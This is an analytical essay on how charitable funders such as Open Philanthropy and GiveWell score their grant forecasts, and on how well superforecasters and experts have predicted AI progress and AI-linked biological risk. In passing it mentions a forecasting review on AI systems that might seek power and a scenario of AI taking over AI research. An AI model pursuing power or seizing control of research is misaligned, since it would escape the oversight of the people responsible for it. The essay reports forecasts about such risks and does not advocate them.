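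The forecasts were well calibrated except for those above 90%, where five of the eight events happened. If each event had a 95% chance, three or more misses would occur less than 1% of the time, so the investigators were probably overconfident, unless the misses had a common cause. Eight forecasts are too few to show how overconfident they were. Using Prieto's method for calculating margins of error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 83%.

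Other signs of overconfidence were weaker. A reader of *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a version of the audit posted on a discussion forum, pointed out in the comments that the forecasts were slightly too extreme at both ends of the scale. Prieto checked this by fitting a straight line to the ten points on the calibration graph. The slope would be 1 if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated and lower if they were overconfident. Its 95% range was 0.772 to 0.996, which suggests a little overconfidence overall.

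For a funder worried about catastrophes, the most important forecasts are those with the lowest probabilities, but only 44 of the settled forecasts in the audit were at 10% or below. If each of those events had a 1% chance, one would expect fewer than one to happen, so 44 forecasts are too few to show whether staff can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Prieto also gives no separate score for AI grants, though he reports that a quarter of the funder's focus areas did no better than chance.

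Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the funder's internal guide to forecasting, thinks discrimination is weak because investigators rarely gather much evidence for a forecast. In his view, people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but discrimination requires evidence about each question. A commenter suggested instead that investigators choose questions they are unsure about. About a third of the settled forecasts were between 40% and 60%, which fits both explanations. If an AI system forecast the same questions and discriminated much better, that would suggest that the investigators had missed useful evidence.

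Prieto compares the score with 0.21 for untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project and 0.150 for the Metaculus community. Neither comparison is very informative, because those forecasters answered different questions and could update their forecasts as news came in, whereas investigators never revise theirs.

Open Philanthropy's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as its short-range ones. This may not generalize to distant risks, because investigators chose what to predict and might have attempted long-range forecasts only where the outcome seemed fairly predictable. Prieto found that long-range forecasts score better than short-range ones on PredictionBook, where users choose their own questions, but that accuracy fell as the time span grew in the Good Judgment Project, where someone else set the questions. Also, only 13% of Open Philanthropy's predictions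 were about outcomes four or more years away.

### Predictions that nobody settled

Of the 1,345 predictions that were due, 602 had not been scored as true or false. Investigators had marked 115 of these as "not assessed" because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, a condition was never met, or the grant never happened. The other 487 were overdue for scoring, mostly because they belonged to active grants that might come up for renewal.

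The overdue predictions could change the result a lot. If their average penalty were 0.30, the combined score for all settled forecasts would rise to 0.25, no better than always predicting 50%. Nothing suggests they were that bad, but Prieto warns against treating them as a random sample. Grants that are still active may have gone better or worse than others, which could affect how accurate the forecasts about them were.

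The investigators also judged whether their own predictions came true, and could have been generous in doubtful cases. Other people can rarely do this for them, because the predictions are so detailed that the investigator is often the only person at the funder who knows what happened.

Another reader worried that investigators would avoid predicting the most important parts of a grant, and suggested that a colleague choose the questions. Open Philanthropy was already trying this, but Prieto expected it to be hard to expand because colleagues need a lot of background to write good questions, investigators have little time to provide it, and much of the information is confidential. His own worry was that investigators might take no more care over forecasts about the whole point of a grant than over those about trivial details, because the Brier score weights both equally.

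Open Philanthropy records whether each predicted event would be good or bad, and only 2% would have been bad. Yet a grant meant to reduce AI risk can do harm. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting discusses the risk that such projects could speed up the development of more capable AI, and concludes that the overall effect is more likely to be good. An investigator could put a probability on a harm like that in the same table as the milestones. Without such forecasts, the funder will learn whether its predictions of good outcomes were well calibrated, but not how well it predicts harms.

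### Whether the forecasts changed any grants

When a reader asked how the forecasts affected grantmaking, Prieto replied, "I'm not sure and I'd have to defer to decision-makers at OP." His impression was that they treated predictions as one piece of evidence among several.

The audit does not show whether forecasting improves grant decisions, because it does not compare grants made with forecasts to grants made without them. Even that comparison would be inconclusive, since the table is optional and investigators who fill it in may be more careful in other ways too. The dashboards could improve later decisions by making staff better forecasters, but Prieto does not compare anyone's accuracy before and after they started using one.

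Open Philanthropy could use data it already has to check whether it is less likely to renew a grant when the grantee falls well short of the investigator's predictions. It should be less willing to renew in those cases, unless it has a good explanation for the shortfall. If renewals were unrelated to shortfalls, the forecasts would probably not be helping the funder hold grantees to its original expectations, which was one of the reasons for recording them.

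The benefits do not have to be large to justify the practice, because it takes little staff time. Investigators made about one prediction for every $1 million granted. If each took five minutes, all 2,850 would have taken about 240 hours, or six weeks of one person's full-time work, spread over six years. Settling the predictions and maintaining the database take more time, but improving a single large grant could still justify all of it.

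No later audit seems to be public. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still said its grantmakers often make predictions to test and refine their judgement.

### GiveWell's predictions

GiveWell's record shows similar mild overconfidence. Of the 660 forecasts it made from 2021 to 2023, 198 had resolved by the time it published *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024). Events it considered likely happened slightly less often than it predicted, and events it considered unlikely happened slightly more often. Among forecasts between 10% and 20%, for example, the average was 17%, but 25% of the events happened. Unlike Open Philanthropy, GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages, so outsiders can see them before the results are known.

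GiveWell learned less from the scores than from its trouble settling some of the questions. In January 2022 it funded a programme that supplies chlorine dispensers for drinking water. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate the programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. It then had too little new data to update its estimate, so it could not settle the forecast on time. Such forecasts are unusually relevant to a funder because they concern the figure that will guide the next grant, but nobody can settle them until someone redoes the analysis.

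GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees tended to be too optimistic about timelines, and it planned annual reviews and training for its researchers. It also started a staff forecasting tournament on elections, Olympic results and whether celebrity couples would stay together. Practice on such questions might improve calibration, but it is unlikely to help anyone tell good water programmes from bad ones.

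GiveWell has since begun to check the results of its grants more directly, in what it calls lookbacks. A programme director describes them in GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) as one of the tools it uses to assess its grants and criticise its own work. One lookback examined a 2023 grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell found that the net campaigns had cut children's risk of death by about 25%, which made the grant about as cost-effective as it had predicted.

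A lookback tests the estimate that justified the grant, while a milestone forecast may test something that hardly mattered to the decision. But lookbacks need a measurable outcome. GiveWell reports more difficulty assessing three grants, worth $13 million in total, that supported advisers to governments. Much AI safety funding is probably more like those grants than like grants for mosquito nets, since it pays for research and policy advice whose effect on the risk nobody can observe directly.

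### Paying outsiders for forecasts

Funders can also buy forecasts. Open Philanthropy has paid Good Judgment Inc., the company behind Good Judgment Open, $231,000 for a forecasting review on AI systems that might seek power and $150,000 for forecasts about bird flu. It also commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus in 2019.

In March 2025, after the US government had frozen much of its foreign aid, GiveWell collected forecasts from 11 outside experts, 25 superforecasters, its own researchers and Metaculus users (GiveWell, 2025). It also gave Claude, a language model, notes from its conversations and asked it for forecasts. The table shows two of the results.

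| Source | US health aid in fiscal year 2026, as a share of 2024 | Pledges to the Global Fund for 2026–2028, as a share of its request |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts | 52% | 59% |
| Superforecasters | 52% | 83% |
| GiveWell researchers | 36% | 66% |
| Metaculus users | 71% | 79% |
| Claude | 68% | 82% |

The Global Fund pays for work on HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Only four or five Metaculus users answered these two questions, and Claude's forecasts were an experiment.

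GiveWell and Open Philanthropy paid $144,000 for Good Judgment Inc's *Superforecasting Global Health Spending* (2025), in which the superforecasters answered six questions, at $24,000 per question. On total health aid, the superforecasters gave the same central estimate as the experts, with a rough 80% range from 18% to 73%. They were much more optimistic than the experts about the Global Fund. GiveWell put little weight on any particular number. It concluded that large cuts were plausible and that nobody could forecast them with confidence.

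GiveWell's *Response to Foreign Aid Cuts* mentions its researchers' forecast of a potential 50% cut and says GiveWell was stepping up its search for grants in response. Over the following year, GiveWell made nearly $50 million in grants in direct response to the cuts. If the superforecasters' work made those grants even 0.3% more effective, it was worth the price.

It is hard to tell whether the forecasts changed GiveWell's decisions. By March the government had already stopped payments and ended projects, so GiveWell had good reason to look for urgent funding gaps whatever the forecasters said. The forecasts could have mattered more for how much money it held back for later years, or whether it concentrated on malaria or HIV. GiveWell has not said what it would have done if the forecasters had expected a cut of only 20%. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September 2026, so it should soon be possible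 to score the five sources against each other, which would help GiveWell decide whose forecasts to buy next time.

One experienced forecaster, commenting on an announcement by Tereick (2024), who led Open Philanthropy's forecasting team, argued that a decision to fund an organisation is already a forecast of what the grant will achieve. The commenter thought superforecasters would be significantly worse than grantmakers at making that forecast. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on short-range questions about world politics, which require less specialist knowledge. A funder could test the claim cheaply by asking a few superforecasters to predict whether grants will meet milestones that its own staff have also forecast.

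### The end of the forecasting fund

Tereick announced that forecasting had become one of Open Philanthropy's official grant areas. His team of two would fund forecasting outside Open Philanthropy and manage its internal forecasts. He hoped to improve high-stakes decisions but said he did not yet know what type of project was most promising. Several readers doubted that forecasting was a good use of charitable money. One suspected that its popularity as a hobby was distorting people's priorities.

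The programme became the Forecasting Fund, which granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. Its last call for proposals offered $8–10 million for AI tools that would improve forecasting and reasoning. In the call, the fund expressed more interest in conditional forecasts of what a policy would do than in forecasts like a candidate's chance of winning an election, where a rise from 45% to 60% would have no clear implications for most people's decisions.

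Applications closed in early February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding the fund down and would support fewer proposals than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Neither the call for proposals nor the fund's page gives a reason, so the closure does not show that the funder had decided forecasting was useless. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including the one for AI. Some other funders also remain interested. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* lists forecasting among the fields the new fund will support.

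### What $100 million bought

The sceptical essay about forecasting appeared that spring, though its author had been drafting it for three years. Its figure of nearly $100 million covers money from funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. The author accepts that a funder may reasonably make risky grants in the hope of a few great successes, but argues that it must stop making them if the successes do not come. The author could find no result from forecasting comparable to those of other charities backed by the movement, which can point to hundreds of millions of hens living outside cages or about 200,000 lives saved from malaria.

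The $100 million is a rough figure. The author added up grants listed in spreadsheets, and agreed to make a correction when the Swift Centre denied having received millions. Another commenter estimated that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future. Even that estimate included groups such as METR, which tests AI systems and would not count as a forecasting organisation to many people.

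The essay also criticizes funding for forecasting, which is separate from Open Philanthropy's internal practice. Most of the money went to platforms, tools and research, and a funder could stop paying for all of them and still ask its staff to write down a few probabilities.

Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in the comments. He agreed with many of the criticisms and wrote that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream" he had long had for it. But he objected to the comparison with hens and malaria. He thinks forecasting research should be judged alongside think tanks and public sources of data, whose many users each benefit a little. Billions of dollars are going into AI policy, and he considers it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions deserve trust.

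The comparison with think tanks is fairer, but it does not show that forecasting is worth the money. Rosenberg has been disappointed by most attempts to measure what think tanks achieve. If nobody knows how much good a typical think tank does, resembling one is weak evidence that forecasting does good. His argument about whom to trust is more promising, because it requires only that competing groups make forecasts that will resolve in time. It also gives scoring a clear purpose, even if no individual forecast changes a decision.

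Other participants gave examples of forecasts that had changed where money went. One thought that research for Open Philanthropy on how hard it would be to grow meat from cells had plausibly redirected millions of dollars to better options, such as campaigns against cages. Another replied that the research might have moved opinion in the wrong direction. A commenter on Tereick's announcement said that forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive had shifted more charitable money in recent years than any other research. If so, forecasts can greatly influence funders. Whether they improved the funders' choices depends on whether the forecasts were right, and funders moved the money before anyone could know that.

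The Founders Pledge employee who joined the discussion thought it was too early to judge, and wanted people to stop treating forecasting as a single activity. For example, helping an influential institution make a habit of forecasting might be worth much more than making good forecasters slightly more precise. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* makes a complaint similar to Story's. It argues that forecasters spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, while senior officials often do not know which risks they should be asking about.

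### A tournament and a call for benchmarks

Rosenberg could not share most details of his institute's influence, including its work with AI companies, but he gave one example that outsiders can partly check. The institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast threats to humanity's survival and debated their disagreements. The participants expected AI systems to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks would do little to resolve people's disagreements about AI's impact.

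Open Philanthropy later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg says the tournament partly inspired this, that the institute was told it had played a role, and that the public announcement cites it. This is better evidence than a private assurance because the citation exists and the funder's action made sense given the result. If current tests will soon be too easy and wouldn't change anyone's mind anyway, a funder that wants early evidence about AI risk has good reason to pay for new ones.

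But the example does not show that scoring forecasts improves decisions. The funder acted on the predictions before most of them could be scored, so it was not relying on their scores. The finding about disagreements came from asking people what evidence would change their minds, and it would have been just as useful if their forecasts had proved inaccurate. This fits what the Founders Pledge employee heard from people at institutions, who valued the discussion more than the probabilities.

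We also don't know what Open Philanthropy would have done without the tournament. AI systems had been outgrowing benchmarks for years, and its staff might have reached the same conclusion from recent test results. Before counting the call for proposals as a success, we would also want to know whether the new benchmarks helped anyone make a better decision about AI.

### How far experts agree on a good proposal

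Funders of AI safety research face a further difficulty because experts may disagree about whether a piece of work is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measured the extent of this disagreement. Its main purpose was to test whether AI systems can judge research proposals.

Claude wrote 135 proposals for experiments in AI safety, three in answer to each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers in the other pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

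| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were strongly confident afterwards. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal, and talking could clear these up. Others were about whether a technique would work.

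Baig and colleagues made their test more reliable by keeping only comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of them, and almost all the others did about as well as chance. AI systems that forecast public events as well as the best people may therefore still be poor at predicting which safety proposal an expert will prefer.

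Disagreement on this scale would make some grant forecasts almost impossible to score well. Suppose one of two proposals really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability

a = r² + (1 − r)² = 1 − 2r(1 − r)

Now suppose an investigator knows for certain which proposal is better, and has to predict which one an expert will prefer. The best available forecast is r, and its expected Brier penalty is

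r(1 − r) = (1 − a)/2

With agreement of 53%, an investigator with perfect judgement could score 0.235, hardly better than someone who always said 50%, and a manager would see almost no discrimination on the dashboard. With agreement of 77%, the same investigator could score 0.115.

The prediction that a trusted expert would call a grantee's work "very good" has this weakness, because the outcome may depend heavily on which expert the funder asks. Asking more experts helps, but slowly. If two experts agree 53% of the time, using the majority view of three experts lowers the best possible score only to 0.22, and using nine lowers it to 0.17. Predicting a milestone, such as hiring two researchers, avoids the problem, but the funder learns much less about whether the research was worth doing.

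Experts might agree more about real grants. The proposals in each group answered the same question and came from the same AI system, so they may have been unusually similar. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion, while a grant investigator can spend much longer and find out about the applicants. Agreement would not show that the experts were right, though, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced useful results.

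A funder could measure how often its investigators agree by having two of them rate the same applications separately before they talk. If they agreed often, it could score their judgements of quality with some confidence. If not, it could score only the cases where both were sure, as Baig and colleagues did. But fewer than one in five of the comparisons in their study met even the first of their conditions, strong confidence after discussion. The applications closest to a funder's cut-off are also likely to be among those its experts are least sure about.

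## How well forecasters have predicted AI so far

Researchers who disagree about which safety proposals are good can still make forecasts about AI, and the outcomes of some of those forecasts are now known. These forecasts offer a first test of the fourth premise, that the benefits of scoring carry over to AI risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, most of which were resolved within months. AI has less history to learn from, and a forecaster may be predicting what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or how much harm they cause. Someone could be good at predicting one of these and poor at predicting the others.

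### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, asking 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged these groups so the two sides could argue with each other, and collected revised forecasts.

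The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2030. For questions with later dates, they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, and they gave prizes for good written explanations. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts.

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
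| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap is large enough to change decisions. For example, a precaution that is worth taking only if the risk of extinction this century exceeds 1% is justified if the experts are right, but not if the superforecasters are.

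Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because there is less risk of embarrassment when a forecast won't be resolved for decades. In support of this, they found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

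### What the first scores showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on four tests of AI.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
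| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. On each of the four tests, the experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from faster progress in language models, so they are closer to one piece of independent evidence than to four.

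An earlier series of contests had a similar result. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers also underestimated progress at first but improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating it. The researchers may have learned from their first results, or they may have followed the field more closely.

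Open Philanthropy examined an AI tournament on Metaculus and found no overall bias toward underestimating or overestimating progress. However, the crowd only narrowly beat chance, so its errors were large even if they cancelled out.

The 2022 participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts could partly reflect general optimism about technology.

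Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Funders should still ask how much a panel of forecasters would add to extrapolating past data before paying for a panel.

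### Accuracy and fear of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped that short-run scores would help to judge the long-run forecasts, but the most accurate forecasters did not share a view about catastrophe that could be given more weight.

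This makes a strong relationship unlikely, but a weak one could have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. Luck in the scores would also make any real relationship look weaker. If lasting skill explained only a third of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.14.

The scores mix questions about AI with questions about hydrogen and nuclear weapons. The experts, who were more worried about AI, did better on the AI questions, which is some reason to trust them more about the speed of progress. But differing views about speed explain only part of their disagreement with the superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070.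 Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high as the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

Even if every superforecaster accepted that AI was advancing quickly, most of the disagreement about catastrophe would remain, because it concerns what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it. A mathematics score is almost no evidence about either. Scoring has therefore not yet shown whose estimates of catastrophe deserve weight. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a comparison over eight years instead of three, but those questions are still mostly about events well short of catastrophe.

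### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the end of 2024, 421 people who follow AI closely answered a survey from the publication AI Digest that asked for predictions about the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts for 2025 with the results.

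| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

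These forecasts were much better than those from the 2022 tournament, although they were made only one year ahead. Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 70% for Cybench, so these participants were not badly overconfident.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast among people who had answered earlier. The median of those earlier forecasts turned out to be about 30 points too low, while the median of forecasts made after the announcement was about 10 points too high, and the errors happened to offset each other when the two groups were pooled.

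An accurate forecast for one year is also weak evidence about the next. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. About fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The jump shows how little time forecasters may have to learn from their mistakes before a benchmark is saturated, though it does not count against participants in the 2025 survey, which had no question about that tier.

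Some forecasters have expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and included many dated predictions. The group reviewed the first of these in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For instance, it had predicted a best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.

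The group graded its own forecasts, and the result depends on the averaging method. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. Because seven of the predictions concern computing power, the group preferred to average by category. This made its forecasts look worse, which is some reassurance about its motives.

In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmark questions than those who expected it later, with averages of −0.014 and 0.059 (higher is better). Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and Epoch AI found that it could easily be due to chance.

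People with short AI timelines don't necessarily forecast benchmark scores more accurately when progress is fast, or less accurately when it is slow, because two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree largely about how far benchmark results translate into useful work, which a yearly survey of benchmarks cannot settle.

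### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys the same people every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in mid-2025 and is due to run for three years, includes computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. This survey defined it as a commercially available system that can outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this agreement would come before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050.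 The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The 2050 midpoint assumes that the event happens this century. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% that it happens by 2050, and the chance would reach 50% some years later.

These dates cannot be scored for a long time, but some of the panel's nearer forecasts already look low. One was about a METR measure of how well AI systems handle long software tasks. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates the task length, in hours of expert human work, at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A further rise of 10% would reach the median forecast, and nearly eight months of the year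 remained.

AI's progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. If the chance is the same each year, that works out to about 6% a year. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The forecast didn't rule out a result this soon, but, like the olympiad result, it came earlier than experts thought likely.

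Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel superforecasters' estimate of how important AI will be by 2040 rose 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts' did. The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group, but they now expect METR's measure to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts expect this in 2030.

The institute first reported that the average expert on its panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A critic argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) that this misrepresented the answers. Participants had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario had happened. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will say so may think the scenario has almost no chance. The institute revised the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but the mistake could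 easily have misled a funder who read only the original headline.

### Lists of the best AI forecasters

If scores could identify a few people who predict AI well, funders could ask them about risk. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has published a chart of how the timelines of prominent AI forecasters have changed, using forecasters it thinks have the best track records. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* moved their predicted dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still.

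The company chose by judgement, partly because few famous people in AI make specific predictions and update them. Yearly surveys provide actual scores. In the 2025 survey, the researcher Ajeya Cotra came third and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists the places of the project's own staff out of 413, including 10th for Jonas Vollmer and 41st for Kokotajlo.

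Kokotajlo's place shows how fragile such rankings are. He came eighth among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement, but the survey had only about a dozen questions, and several of them depended on the general speed of progress that year. Someone who guessed that speed correctly would have done well on most of those. Separating skill from one lucky guess would take several years of good results, over both fast and slow periods. For now, a high place is a poor reason to adopt someone's estimate of extinction risk, though it does make their arguments worth reading.

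### Revenue and public concern

Forecasts of how far AI spreads through society have a more mixed record than forecasts of benchmarks. Respondents to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% confidence intervals contained the answer, the worst result in the survey.

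Part of the error arose because the organisers supplied a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion that was some months old, when the true figure was nearer $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. The participants expected AI to transform the world soon, yet they still underestimated how fast customers would pay for it.

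Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters did worse on these questions partly because good data to extrapolate from was scarcer.

*AI 2027* came closer on revenue. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company in 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted $55 billion for 2026, and OpenAI had about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). But the scenario was too optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research, which matters more to its argument than revenue does. The AI Futures Project says this is mainly because it overestimated how much AI was already helping when it made the forecast.

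### Biological risk

Forecasts of AI's effect on biological risk have been wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on a survey of 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

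An AI model's score on a written test does not show that it can help an amateur make a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time. Only 5.2% of the people with AI finished the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

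Seventy-seven forecasters predicted both figures before they knew the results. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median predictions with the actual results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

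The superforecasters were the most accurate group here, although they had been the least accurate on AI benchmarks. The virologists made the worst forecasts despite knowing the work best, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. It is less clear how far they overestimated how much AI helps, because only nine people in the trial finished the main tasks. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps, and a later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The benefit was much larger on computer-based biology tasks, where *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found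 that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Newer models might also do better in the laboratory.

The two surveys together offer an unusual check on a conditional forecast. Experts in the first said the yearly risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if AI matched the virologists. AI then matched them. But before seeing the trial's results, the 77 forecasters in the second survey still put the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028 at a median of 0.3%. The two groups were different, and some forecasters may not have heard about o3. Others may have decided, once AI had passed the test, that it mattered less than it had seemed. A funder who had planned to act as soon as AI passed the test would have been relying on a number that the later panel did not share.

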